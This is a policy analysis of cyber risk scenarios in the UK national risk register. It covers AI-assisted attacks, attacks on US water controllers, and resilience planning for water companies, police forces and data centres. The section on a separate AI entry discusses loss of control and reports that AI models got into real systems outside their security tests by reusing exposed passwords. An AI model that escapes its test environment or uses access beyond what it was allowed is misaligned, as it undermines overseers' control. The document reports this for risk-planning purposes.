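The best evidence against the more alarming reading comes from the NCSC, which wrote in its post of 24 November that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the tools gave attackers no capability they would otherwise have lacked. It called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. CyberScoop, a cyber security news outlet, reported that the NCSC also said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

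The Annual Review supports the same conclusion. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, a deceptive message, misuse of a valid account, or a weakness in a remote service. The NCSC wrote in the review's chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally.

Neglected security weaknesses have led to serious damage even without the latest AI models. Ransomware crippled Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council for Scotland's Western Isles, in November 2023. Auditors later found that many of the weaknesses involved had been on record since 2021–22 but had not been fixed. A council in that position would do better to fix its known faults than to commission a study of AI.

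Someone making this case might also point out that nationally significant incidents have fallen by about 60%. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, gives the 2025 figure as 204 out of 429 incidents. In the year to August 2026, it was 80 out of 337.

That fall is weak evidence. On 22 April, Horne said the NCSC was still handling about four nationally significant incidents a week (Tabahriti, 2026). At that rate, it would have handled more than 130 between the start of September and then, well above the eventual total for the whole year. He may have been repeating the previous review's average, or the NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents. The review year also ended in August, just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks.

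A more serious difficulty is that good practice has become harder. Cyber Essentials has allowed organisations 14 days to install critical updates. On 1 December the NCSC asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". An organisation could meet the 14-day limit every time and still be too slow to stop current attackers. If defenders have to work much faster to stay equally safe, AI has made the threat worse, even if attackers use no new techniques.

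The NCSC's two posts, published a week apart, also conflict less than they appear to. In November it described attacks by people using open models and resold access. In December it was responding to a test of the strongest models with their safeguards off. The attackers it had seen were probably some months behind the capabilities shown in that test. If open models trail the strongest models by four to six months, they could match the December result between April and June 2027.

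On the evidence so far, AI has made familiar attacks quicker and cheaper, and the AISI tests are a reason to expect more in 2027. Planners can keep the register's scenarios but should now assume that they will have less time to fix a newly published flaw and that neighbouring organisations may suffer attacks in the same week. They should also check the date of any assessment they rely on. The NCSC said in December that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and officials completed the register itself before AISI published the Zero Energy results.

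### Observations that would settle the question

Several changes would show that attackers had gained new abilities and not only speed.

| What to watch | Position in late 2026 | Change that would suggest new abilities |
|---|---|---|
| How attackers get in | 88% of incidents at large organisations began in four familiar ways | More attacks use flaws that have no patch yet |
| Which organisations suffer | The NCSC is most concerned about those below its standards | Organisations that meet the standards suffer about as often |
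| Who attacks infrastructure | About 75% of incidents linked to states | The total rises while the states' share falls |
| Tests on simulated networks | Models beat a hardened IT network that nobody was defending | Models succeed against active defenders, or on simulated control systems |

The 88% in the first row could hold steady even if the threat changed, because a brand-new flaw in a public-facing application would still count as one of the four familiar routes. To reveal such a change, the NCSC would have to report separately how many attacks used flaws that had no patch. Victims may also not know whether an attacker used AI, so counts of AI-assisted attacks are less reliable than counts of all attacks.

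The second row is the most useful to people who set budgets. Once open models can match the December results, well-defended organisations will face attackers with roughly the tools that AISI tested. If those organisations still escape serious harm, that will be strong evidence for the NCSC's advice to concentrate on the basics. If they don't, meeting the current standards will no longer be enough, and operators of essential services will need to plan for some attackers getting in.

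### Whether AI should have its own entry

In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't readily stop it. Unlike everything above, it doesn't require a human attacker.

Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered for the government on 25 February in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026). He wrote that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the government had covered it in its analysis of such risks. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate register of the full range of AI risks, including loss-of-control scenarios. He did not promise or rule out an entry in the national register, and the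 Guide and press release do not name one among the additions of July 2026.

The case against a separate entry for AI-assisted attacks is convincing. The water entry already covers an AI-assisted attack on a water company, so a second entry would count the same event twice. An entry also needs a scenario that starts at some point and calls for an emergency response, and "attackers have better tools" doesn't describe one. The rule that departments must show how chronic risks worsen acute ones is a better solution, provided they follow it and publish some of the results.

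The main argument for giving AI its own entry is that it could raise many risks at once. The same cheap tools could lead to attacks on water, police and data centres in one month, and the register scores each of those separately. But adding a scenario of simultaneous attacks would address this without an entry for AI, and would also cover a war in which a hostile state used conventional hacking against several services.

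Loss of control is harder to dismiss because no existing cyber attack entry covers it. Officials estimate the likelihood of an attack partly from the attacker's intent, but a loss of control may involve no attacker. In the summer of 2026, according to Martin, AI models made by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic got into real systems outside the security tests they were undergoing, mostly by simple methods such as reusing exposed passwords. None of these incidents came near the register's threshold of national harm.

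Another argument is that companies and local planners may not be able to see the analysis. They use the national register, but Jarvis didn't mention any way for them to use the department's AI register, and a hospital or water company can't prepare for a scenario it has never seen.

Opponents can reply that officials base scenarios on intelligence, data or historical precedent, and that a severe loss of control has no precedent. Any percentage would be a guess, and printing it beside the figures for floods would make it look more reliable than it is. The consequences, such as failed networks and interrupted services, would also overlap with existing entries. And AI changes so quickly that a scenario might be out of date before the next edition.

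The register could include loss of control despite the lack of precedent, since it already includes "disease X", a pandemic from an unidentified pathogen, and gives it a likelihood of 5–25%. Past pandemics give officials some basis for that figure, whereas loss of control has no similar record. But the government could publish a scenario without a score, as it did for military attacks in 2023. Planners outside government could then test whether they could disconnect an AI system they rely on and keep working.

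## Planning for a cyber attack on a water company

In the register's scenario, attackers use destructive malware, which wipes or disables computers, to cut a water company off from its own operational technology. The attack causes major disruption to water and wastewater services for a large population, and recovery could take several months, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The disruption could kill people and harm the physical and mental health of others.

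No real attack on a water system appears to have gone that far. But in 2026, attacks in the United States repeatedly left operators unable to see or control their equipment, apparently without destructive malware.

### The attacks on American water systems

The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The FBI and the US government's cyber security agency, CISA, warned on 7 April in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that hackers affiliated with Iran were disrupting controllers in the water, energy and local government sectors. The hackers reached controllers that their owners had connected to the internet without adequate protection, and in a few cases caused operational disruption and financial losses.

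The agencies updated the advisory on 22 July to report that the hackers had altered the programs on some controllers to disable alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without warning to the operators. At one site the altered program still did its normal job but overrode the instructions that kept the equipment within safe limits.

A new wave of attacks began five days later. By 30 July utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees the security of American water systems. The attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor their equipment and in some cases could not use it. The effects included flooding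 and loss of water pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated ground water can seep into the pipes, and utilities may then have to tell customers to boil their water.

The attackers disrupted controls at water towers and treatment plants in more than 30 Minnesota communities, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reported that officials in Clayton County, outside Atlanta, issued a brief boil-water advisory after a pump station failed in the middle of the night. CISA confirmed that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and forced some utilities to run their systems by hand for a sustained period. Officials found no evidence of contaminated drinking water.

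The known extent of the attacks grew during August. Unnamed sources told CBS News that at least a dozen states had reported incidents (*At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*), and CISA later said more than 100 internet-exposed systems were attacked in July. Most of these systems were individual controllers, according to *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026), and one utility may own several. SC Media's headline, *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*, may therefore overstate the number of utilities affected.

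The FBI and EPA did not name a culprit in their July alert. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attack but had not reached a definite conclusion. President Trump publicly rejected the idea, according to ANI's *US Water Cyberattacks Widen to 7 States; Iran Eyed* (2026).

The case against Iran has since grown stronger. On 30 November the security company Palo Alto Networks published Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), which analyses a long campaign by CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, Geller (2026) attributed the earlier attacks on American water utilities to the same group. This doesn't prove who carried out each incident in July, since anyone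 who found an unprotected controller could have copied the method.

The claim that AI played a part rests mainly on a separate warning. In August the FBI, the National Security Agency and other US bodies warned of AI-generated malware aimed at Siemens controllers in the energy, water and agriculture sectors, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware*. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack tools. They did not identify the attackers.

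The July alert concerned controllers from a different manufacturer, Rockwell Automation, and the FBI and EPA did not mention AI in it. Locking an operator out of an unprotected controller doesn't require AI. According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), CyberAv3ngers didn't need custom malware either and probably used ordinary engineering software. Planners therefore shouldn't cite the July attacks as examples of AI-assisted hacking.

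The August warning is better evidence than the tests on simulated office networks because it directly concerns operational technology. However, it is mainly evidence about how attackers write their tools. TechRadar reported what those tools could do to a water system but did not describe an outage they had caused.

### Incidents in the UK and Ireland

The Drinking Water Inspectorate, which oversees drinking water quality in England and Wales, received 15 reports between January 2024 and 20 October 2025 under the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, the UK's security and resilience rules for essential services. Five of the reports concerned cyber attacks, according to The Record's *Hackers are attacking Britain's drinking water suppliers* (2025). The five attacks affected systems that the regulations do not cover, and none interrupted the supply of safe water.

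The five reports were voluntary, so the true number of incidents may be higher. At the time, companies had a legal duty to report a cyber incident only if it disrupted an essential service. A company that found an intruder in its control systems could have kept the discovery to itself if service had not been disrupted.

Other counts cover different kinds of incident. Beyond the Vote (2025), a website that summarises committee papers, described a letter in which the Inspectorate told MPs of nine mandatory reports in 2024 alone, under the heading of rising cyber security events. Not all nine can have been cyber attacks if the later figure of five in almost two years is right. They probably include operational failures, which the regulations also cover. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, received eight reports of cyber incidents from water companies in the year to August 2024, but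 those concerned personal data.

The best-known British case, a ransomware attack on South Staffs Water, hit the company's office IT. The case in Britain or Ireland closest to the register's scenario occurred in Ireland in December 2023. A pro-Iran group attacked a brand of control equipment because it was Israeli, and residents of a remote area on the west coast had no water for several days.

CyberAv3ngers may now be interested in British water companies too. Unit 42 wrote that the group had targeted water, wastewater and energy organisations in the US and the UK, and Geller read this as covering both sectors in both countries. But ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) listed the targets as American water utilities and the British energy sector. A British water company has good reason to check its controllers either way, but it would need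 better evidence to tell its board that the group has attacked UK water supplies.

| Case | What attackers reached | Effect on services | Distance from the register's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, December 2023 | Control equipment | No water for several days | A small population, and days instead of months |
| UK, January 2024 to October 2025 | Systems outside the NIS rules | None on the supply of safe water | No loss of supply |
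| US, March to July 2026 | Controllers, displays and alarms | Disruption and financial loss in a few cases | No reported outage for a large population |
| US, from 27 July 2026 | Controllers at water towers, treatment plants and other sites | Pressure loss, flooding, boil-water notices and manual running | Many places, but local effects |

The American cases are a limited guide to what an attack could do in Britain, partly because the two countries organise their water supply differently. About 81% of American community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and most have no connection to their neighbours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). An attack on one usually stays local. British water companies tend to be much larger, so a single intrusion could affect far more people, although a large company can also afford more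 specialist staff.

The July attacks also suggest how a local problem could become regional without malware spreading between sites. The FBI and EPA noted that contractors had set up similar networks for several of the victims. An attacker who finds a weakness in one of these networks can try the same attack on the contractor's other customers. A British company with hundreds of pumping stations may have the same weakness at many of them, especially if one contractor installed the equipment.

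Malware may be the least useful detail in the register's scenario. A company that took that detail literally might buy software that detects malicious programs and still miss an intruder who changes a controller with the manufacturer's own tools. The preparations below start with the weakness that the attackers used in the American cases.

### Finding the control equipment and taking it off the internet

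A water company can't protect equipment that it doesn't know it has, so it should list everything that an attacker could use to disrupt the supply, including automatic shutdown systems and the screens that operators watch. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Drinking Water 2025* gives both as examples of operational technology.

The company can compile the list from records and network scans, or it can send engineers to inspect each site. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* passes on a warning that operators, suppliers and contractors have fitted mobile-network modems that may not be in any record and that routine scans can miss. CISA gave the same warning to utilities with mature security programmes. Site visits find more than scans but cost more. If an engineer can inspect two sites a day, covering 400 sites would take 200 working days.

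A cheaper approach is to compare the list with mobile phone bills and contractors' invoices, then visit the sites where the records don't match. A SIM card that nobody can match to a site, or a contractor who dials in to repair an unlisted device, is a sign that the list is incomplete.

For each device, the list should record whether it controls equipment or only monitors it, because the harm in July depended partly on that difference. It should also record when the manufacturer will stop supporting the device. The FBI and EPA recommend a 12-month forecast of these dates, reviewed every quarter. Replacing old controllers is expensive, so the forecast is most useful if the people who set the budget see it.

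The next step is to remove every controller from the open internet. This would probably have stopped most of the July attacks, since many of the affected controllers were connected directly through a modem, with no firewall. The company can either cut the connection altogether or move it behind a secure gateway or onto a private mobile network. Cutting it is simpler and safer, but someone has to drive to the site to change a setting. A gateway preserves remote control but needs ongoing maintenance.

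Companies can also undo this step by accident. A contractor fixing a fault may restore an old modem setting that lets anyone on the internet reach the controller. The controller will still work normally, so the company will notice the mistake only if it reads the modem logs or checks its own systems from outside regularly, not just before an audit.

Checking only the models in an official warning is risky too. The Rockwell models in the FBI and CISA's updated advisory were different from those in the alert eight days later. The agencies had said that any exposed controller could be a target, but a utility that searched only for the listed models could have missed the ones attackers hit next.

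Many controllers also have a physical switch that blocks changes to their programs. The main drawback is that someone must visit the site whenever the program needs updating. Engineers should check that the program is sound before using the switch, because it will also protect a program that has already been sabotaged. The most common failure is that someone leaves the switch in the wrong position after maintenance, which a colleague can see at the next visit.

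### Separating networks and controlling remote access

The NCSC advises operators of critical infrastructure to separate their office IT from their operational technology. The main purpose is to stop ransomware in the email or billing system from reaching the treatment works. Don Smith of the security company Sophos told The Record that everyday attacks like these are the most likely threat to critical infrastructure, and that companies should not neglect them in favour of exotic ones. Separation would have done little against the July attackers, who did not need to go through an office network.

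Complete separation is rarely practical, because office staff need data on flows, water quality and energy use. A company can let data out but block commands coming in. It may then have to run two sets of servers and user accounts, and staff will find some tasks slower. The separation tends to weaken as people add temporary connections and never remove them.

A good way to test whether the control and office networks are independent is to disconnect the office network for a few hours, at a quiet time and with engineers on site. If the control room loses its displays, passwords or telephone list, the two networks still depend on each other. It is much better to learn this in a planned test than during a ransomware attack, when the company may have to disconnect the office network in a hurry.

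Engineers and contractors will still need some remote access. CISA recommends that they all use a secure gateway or another centrally managed route and never connect directly to a controller. Opening this route only for booked jobs is safer than leaving it open at all times, but it is slower, and a few hours' delay matters if a pump fails at night. A central gateway is also a valuable target and a single point of failure, so the company needs a way to work without it.

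Intruders can be hard to spot. CyberAv3ngers rented servers that held commercial engineering software, so the group's activity could look like authorised work. A company can catch some intruders by comparing each remote session with its maintenance schedule and phoning the contractor straight away if no job matches. This takes staff time every day, and it fails if contractors share accounts, because the company can't tell whose session it was.

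### Running the system by hand

The FBI and EPA found that the damage in July depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that an earlier attack forced an American water system to temporarily stop pumping at one station and run the system by hand. For a British company, manual operation could limit the disruption to a difficult month and prevent the more severe disruption in the register's scenario.

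The company first has to decide which sites it would run by hand, since it is unlikely to have enough people for all of them. Large treatment works and the pumping stations that fill the main reservoirs would normally come first. Some newer sites may have no local controls, and the money spent adding them may never bring a return.

Labour is the largest cost. Keeping one person at a site around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Forty sites would need 168 people. A company could manage for a few days with overtime and borrowed staff, but the register's scenario lasts months. The people who know how to run a works by hand may also be close to retirement, so the company would have to pay to train their successors.

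An afternoon's drill will reveal a seized valve or a missing key, but it won't show whether the night shift can take over safely or whether the rota will hold for a month. Companies should run at least some exercises through a full day and a change of shift. They should also record how long each site takes to reach stable manual operation, because if that time rises from year to year, it is an early sign that staff are losing their skills.

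Staff also need to know when to switch to manual control. If attackers have altered the displays and disabled the alarms, control room staff may see nothing wrong. Measurements that don't pass through the controller, such as a mechanical pressure gauge or a hand-held chlorine test, guard against this. These checks take time and will almost always agree with the screen, so staff may be tempted to skip them or copy the screen's figure into the log. A manager can look for logged readings that match the display too exactly. The plan should let the operator on duty switch to manual after an unexplained difference between a check and the screen, without waiting for proof of an attack.

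### Keeping clean backups

A water company needs copies of its controllers' programs so that it can restore any it loses. It should keep some of the copies offline, where destructive malware can't reach them. Storage is cheap, and most of the cost is the time engineers spend checking the copies and practising how to restore them.

Backups may also contain an attacker's changes. At the American site where attackers overrode the safety limits, a routine backup taken afterwards would have preserved the malicious instructions. The FBI and EPA therefore advise utilities to check a backup for malicious changes before using it. Engineers can do this by comparing it with a known good version, if they have one.

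How far back to keep backups is a matter of judgement. CyberAv3ngers spent 18 months building and rotating its servers, so a company that keeps only the last three months of backups may have nothing from before an intrusion. But an old backup won't include later legitimate changes, such as a new pump or a different chemical dose. Engineers can bring it up to date if the company keeps a dated record of every authorised change. Any change that isn't in the record is a warning sign of either an attack or careless maintenance.

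A water company also needs working equipment on which to restore its backups. Manufacturers may no longer sell the older models, so the company may need to buy spares years in advance or accept having to redesign some sites during the emergency.

Recovery could take several months, as in the register's scenario, because engineers may have to restore sites a few at a time. Suppose malware has disabled the controls at 200 sites, and the company's engineers can rebuild and test two sites each working day. The work would take 100 working days, or 20 weeks. Hiring contractors to double the number of qualified engineers would halve the time, but other companies may need the same contractors that month. A company can estimate its own recovery time by timing the full restoration of one site.

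### Arranging alternative water

If the taps run dry, the company has to deliver water by tanker or in bottles. A common planning minimum is 10 litres per person per day. Companies should check this against the current Security and Emergency Measures Direction, the government's legal instruction to water companies on emergency planning, because every number below is proportional to the minimum.

For 500,000 people the calculation is:

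500,000 people × 10 litres = 5,000,000 litres a day

5,000,000 litres ÷ 30,000 litres per tanker ≈ 167 tanker loads a day

The number of tankers the company needs depends on how quickly each one can fill, drive, unload and return. At four trips a day, it needs 42 tankers. If traffic or slow unloading cuts that to two trips, it needs 84. The plan should therefore specify how many trips each tanker can make a day, as well as the number of tankers, and include enough drivers to cover those trips.

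Supplying bottled water instead would take 2.5 million two-litre bottles a day, and handing them out may be harder than buying them. With 2.4 people in an average household, about 208,000 households would each have to collect 24 litres (24 kilograms) a day. A collection point that served 300 households an hour for 12 hours would reach 3,600, so the company would need 58 points. People who can't drive or carry heavy loads would also need deliveries.

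The outage in Tunbridge Wells in late 2025, which was not a cyber attack, shows how quickly a much smaller emergency can strain a company. The town has roughly 60,000 people. Even if everyone there had lost their supply, the same minimum would have required 600,000 litres a day, or 20 tanker loads, which is less than an eighth of the amount in the half-million example.

The company was not ready even for an emergency on that scale. The Drinking Water Inspectorate (2026) found that it lacked sufficient plans for outages and alternative supplies, and had not learned the lessons of a 2018 freeze and several local incidents in 2022 and 2023. It began using tankers and asking other companies for help before it formally notified the Inspectorate on 30 November. A company that struggles to plan for 20 loads a day is unlikely to be able to arrange 167 at short notice.

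Help from neighbouring companies is the cheapest reserve but also the least certain in a cyber attack, because the same attackers might hit several companies in one week and each would want its own tankers. Hire firms may also have promised the same vehicles to more than one customer. Companies can check for this by all ringing their suppliers on an agreed date to ask how many tankers would arrive within 24 hours. If the suppliers promise more vehicles in total than they own, the plans are unrealistic.

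Tankers cannot sustain a large population through the whole recovery period in the register's scenario. Supplying 500,000 people for 90 days would take 15,000 loads, and 10 litres per person a day would not cover washing or flushing toilets. Alternative supplies are mainly a stopgap while staff get the mains working by hand. Reconnecting 50,000 people saves about 17 loads a day, which is a strong argument for spending on manual operation before hiring a larger fleet.

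The register's scenario also includes wastewater. If sewage pumps stop, waste can back up into streets and homes or spill into rivers, even where the taps still work. Companies therefore need portable pumps and a separate fleet of tankers to carry sewage away, because a vehicle that has carried sewage can't safely deliver drinking water.

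## Planning for the loss of police systems and data centres

A police force runs mostly on office computers and databases, so ordinary ransomware could disable much of it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the register's police entry describes an attack that compromises investigations and prosecutions, endangers staff and cuts officers off from intelligence. In this scenario, frontline policing becomes less effective, which puts lives and property at risk. The worst effects last several days, and disruption could last months.

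In April, the National Police Chiefs' Council gave Parliament evidence with a fuller version of the scenario, in which malware or ransomware spreads across national and local platforms and quickly affects every UK force, or a critical number of forces in one region. Forces withdraw from their core systems to contain the breach, then spend up to several months rebuilding and securing them.

Much of the disruption in this scenario therefore comes from the forces' own decision to disconnect. A senior officer may have to decide, with little information, whether to shut down the dispatch system now or risk losing every system later. A force should settle in advance who can make that decision outside office hours. *When a cyberattack becomes a public safety incident* (2026), published by the American trade site Police1, likewise advises police chiefs to make their command decisions before dispatch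 and records systems fail.

A police force in difficulty would normally borrow staff or a control room from its neighbours, but in a scenario this large the neighbours may have lost their systems too.

### What stops when each system fails

When someone dials 999 and asks for the police, an operator connects the call to a force control room. A call handler types the details into the dispatch system, which shows staff the location, the open incidents and the officers who are free. If that system fails, the phones may still work, but staff can no longer see this information. They also lose the history of each address, so officers could enter a home with a record of violence without warning.

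Police officers use national databases to check whether a person is wanted or a car is stolen. Without them, an officer can still stop a car but may have to let a wanted driver go.

Digital evidence includes body-worn video, interview recordings and data from phones. A week without access to it delays charging decisions and court hearings. Doubt about the integrity of the files is worse, because a prosecution may fail if nobody can show that the evidence is unaltered.

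Outside suppliers run or support many of these systems, and some hold police data on their own computers. An attack on a supplier may therefore disrupt a force's services or expose its officers' personal details, even if the attacker never enters the force's own network.

The police chiefs also named fuel, energy, telecommunications and geospatial services, such as digital maps, as critical to policing. A plan that covers only the force's own computers would miss all four.

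### What police leaders and inspectors found

The police chiefs told the Lords committee that easier access to malicious tools, AI-enhanced attack methods and geopolitical instability had raised the cyber risk. They gave no figures for AI and no example of an AI-assisted attack on a force, so their evidence adds little to what is known about the threat nationally. They also warned that attackers could reach police data through suppliers, and the evidence for that is much stronger.

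The policing inspectorate for England and Wales published a report on cyber security on 27 October 2026. Since 2021, hackers had repeatedly breached suppliers that held police information (Martin, 2026). The inspectorate didn't name the suppliers or say whether the attackers had stolen data. It found that most supplier contracts included no ongoing security checks, and that some staff couldn't say whether suppliers had to report incidents promptly.

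The Police Digital Service, which monitors cyber threats across policing, recorded 252 incidents in the first three months of 2026, or nearly three a day. It also recorded 796 near misses, which harmed no data or systems. The 252 incidents include accidental disclosures by staff as well as malware, so the total is a poor measure of how often attackers succeed.

Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK police and fire services urged to bolster cyber capabilities* that technology leaders told inspectors old systems were their greatest strategic risk. Inspectors also found weak passwords and poor control of accounts when staff joined, changed jobs or left. These faults are cheaper to fix than old systems, and forces can start on them straight away.

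In July 2026 the Police National Legal Database confirmed that hackers had stolen the contact details of officers and staff. West Yorkshire Police runs the database, a reference service that every force in England and Wales uses. *UK's Police National Legal Database Reveals Data Breach* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the breach also affected the database's sister service, Ask the Police. *Over 100,000 UK Police and staff have personal data leaked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives the number of people in its headline, while *Hackers Claim They Stole a Directory of 135,000 UK Police Contacts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports the hackers' claim of 135,000 records. Both figures could be right if some people had more than one record.

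The second breach was at Dyfed-Powys Police, which identified an attack on 14 September. The attack disrupted some non-emergency systems and may have exposed staff information. The summary of *Dyfed-Powys Police hit by cyber attack* (Davies, 2026) read "Police don't believe personal data was compromised", but *Welsh police force cyberattack sparks investigation into staff information* (The News International, 2026) shows that the force's reassurance covered only members of the public.

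The breaches are good evidence of the danger to staff in the register's scenario. Neither appears to have stopped a force from answering emergency calls, so they are weak evidence that attackers could disable many forces at once.

The *Principal Risk Register May 2026* (2026) for the North Yorkshire police area lists "Potential Cyber Attack on critical Infrastructure" with a red rating and a score of 16, the highest of its eight risks. The risk's title doesn't specify whether the target is the force's own systems. The December 2025 version already included the same risk, seven months before the national entry appeared.

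The score of 16 may not mean four for likelihood times four for impact, because other risks in the same register score 11, 13 and 14, and none of those is the product of two whole numbers from one to five. The scale also has no published maximum, so the score is useful for ranking North Yorkshire's risks but not for comparing them with the national ones.

The second-highest risk, at 14, is limited supply and volatile prices of equipment such as computer hardware and vehicles. The two risks could easily combine, since a force rebuilding after an attack may need hundreds of new computers in the same month as neighbouring forces.

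The inspectorate criticised the government for leaving policing out of the 2025 national register, the Government Cyber Action Plan and the cyber security bill. The new police entry corrects the first of these omissions. In *Are we ready?* (2026), published in November, the Lords committee that took the police chiefs' evidence urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber regulation, according to *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026).

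### An attack on shared data centres

A colocation data centre is a building where many organisations rent space for their own servers and share power, cooling and physical security. In the register's scenario, a sophisticated attack on one or more of these centres disrupts services and lets attackers copy customer information, intellectual property or operational details. Disaster recovery takes days to weeks, but restoring the information could take years.

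The gap between those two recovery times matters to a police force, which might restart its case management system within a week on servers elsewhere but still lack files that nobody had backed up. If attackers have also stolen the name of an informant or the new address of a domestic abuse victim, the force has to protect that person, however quickly it restores its systems.

A force can depend on a data centre without renting space in it, because its suppliers may rent space there. If two suppliers use the same building, paying one to back up the other gives little protection against the loss of that building.

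The register has a separate entry for accidental disruption of data infrastructure, which the UK government rates "significant", one level above the cyber attack. That is a reason to plan for the loss of a data centre whatever the cause, but it doesn't show that accidents do more harm, since the cyber attack probably has the average score for all cyber attacks.

### A failure with no attacker

The entry on digital resilience failure describes a shutdown of communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting, and widespread smartphone failure. A police force that plans to fall back on officers' mobile phones could therefore lose them in the same event.

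Officials modelled the entry on CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024, which made Windows computers show an error screen and locked out their users. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* cites Microsoft's estimate that the fault affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The fault still grounded flights and interrupted critical hospital care (GAO, 2024), because airlines and hospitals used the software.

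When systems fail, a control room supervisor can't tell at first whether the cause is an attack or a bad update. A government witness told UK Parliament that malicious attacks and accidental outages both have immediate and profound effects. Staff should therefore switch to paper once a service has been down for a set time. If the plan requires someone to confirm an attack first, staff could lose an hour waiting for a diagnosis that doesn't change what they must do.

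The cause matters more once the fallback is running:

| Decision | Attack | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect other systems? | Probably, to stop the attacker from spreading | Only those due to receive the update |
| Restore at once? | Only after checking that the attacker has gone and the backups are clean | Yes, once the supplier has a tested fix |
| Wipe affected machines? | Keep copies first, as evidence | Only if the fix doesn't work |
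| Warn people about stolen data? | Possibly | Usually unnecessary |

Defences against intruders also don't stop a trusted supplier from sending a bad file. The faulty product in 2024 was a security tool, which is why PwC's *Building resilience for severe but plausible scenarios* recommended listing the provider of such tools as a critical resource. A duplicate control room offers little protection if it runs the same software and receives the same update at the same time.

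Staggering updates would help, but conflicts with the NCSC's request to patch internet-facing systems within hours. A reasonable compromise is to update a few of the less important machines first, wait an hour or two, then update the rest, with the main and reserve control rooms in different groups. Some security products update automatically, so the force needs to ask each supplier whether those updates can be delayed.

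Repairs can be slow even after a fix is available. CrowdStrike issued one quickly, but technicians needed direct access to some machines, according to the consultancy Control Risks. If a force had 3,000 locked computers and each took ten minutes to repair, the work would take 500 hours. Twenty technicians would each need just over three eight-hour shifts. They should repair the control room's computers first, and they need printed instructions and passwords that they can reach without the network.

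### Ranking services by how long each can be down

Heaton (2026) argues in *NCSC has written down how to recover* that most continuity plans list whom to call and where the backups are, but not which parts of the organisation must work first. The July 2026 NCSC guidance he describes includes a stage called recovery to "minimum viable operations". For a police force, that means the smallest set of services it needs to still protect people.

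The times below are a plausible starting point, and each force would need to set its own.

| Service | Longest tolerable gap | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Answering 999 calls and sending officers | Minutes | Paper cards, spare phones and radio |
| Knowing where officers are | Minutes | Radio roll call at fixed times |
| Custody records | One hour | Paper records of detention times and welfare checks |
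| Checks on people, vehicles and addresses | A few hours | A working force elsewhere, and an offline list of the most dangerous addresses |
| Evidence for court | One or two days | Offline copies for cases due that week |
| Training records and routine reports | Weeks | None |

Technicians can't always restore services in this order, because some systems depend on others. If call handlers log in through a central account system, technicians have to restore that system before dispatch. Each service therefore needs a list of what it depends on. If every department has marked its own system as critical, senior managers probably haven't decided which systems can wait.

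### Setting up paper and radio working

The control room needs numbered incident cards, printed maps, a printed phone list and a board showing where each patrol is. Police radios use a separate national network, so they should still work if a force loses its own computers. But dispatchers often reach that network through desktop consoles, which may fail too. Keeping charged handheld radios in the control room is a cheap safeguard.

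The force should also save a list of open incidents and patrol locations to an isolated laptop about every 15 minutes. Otherwise, staff will begin an outage without knowing which emergencies are already under way. The list will be sensitive, so the force should encrypt the laptop and keep it in a locked cabinet.

These supplies cost little, but they go out of date. A supervisor can ring five numbers from the printed phone list each month. If two are wrong, the rest of the folder probably needs checking too.

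### Mapping shared suppliers

For every service near the top of the ranking, the force should record the supplier, its main subcontractors, the data centre and the security software. Any name listed for both a service and its fallback is a weakness. Neighbouring forces should compare their lists, because a supplier that seems minor to each of them may serve the whole region.

Suppliers may refuse to disclose where they keep data, and a force has little leverage mid-contract. At renewal, it can ask for a deadline for reporting incidents, access to security logs and a right to test recovery. *Watchdog Warns Police and Fire Service Must Urgently Improve Cybersecurity* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the inspectorate recommended that suppliers hold Cyber Essentials certificates. Holding a certificate is not evidence that a supplier can restore a police system in two days.

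The force also needs to know how to disconnect each supplier and which systems will stop working as a result. Otherwise, staff may hesitate to cut off a supplier under attack, or cut it off and disable their own custody system.

### Protecting sensitive records

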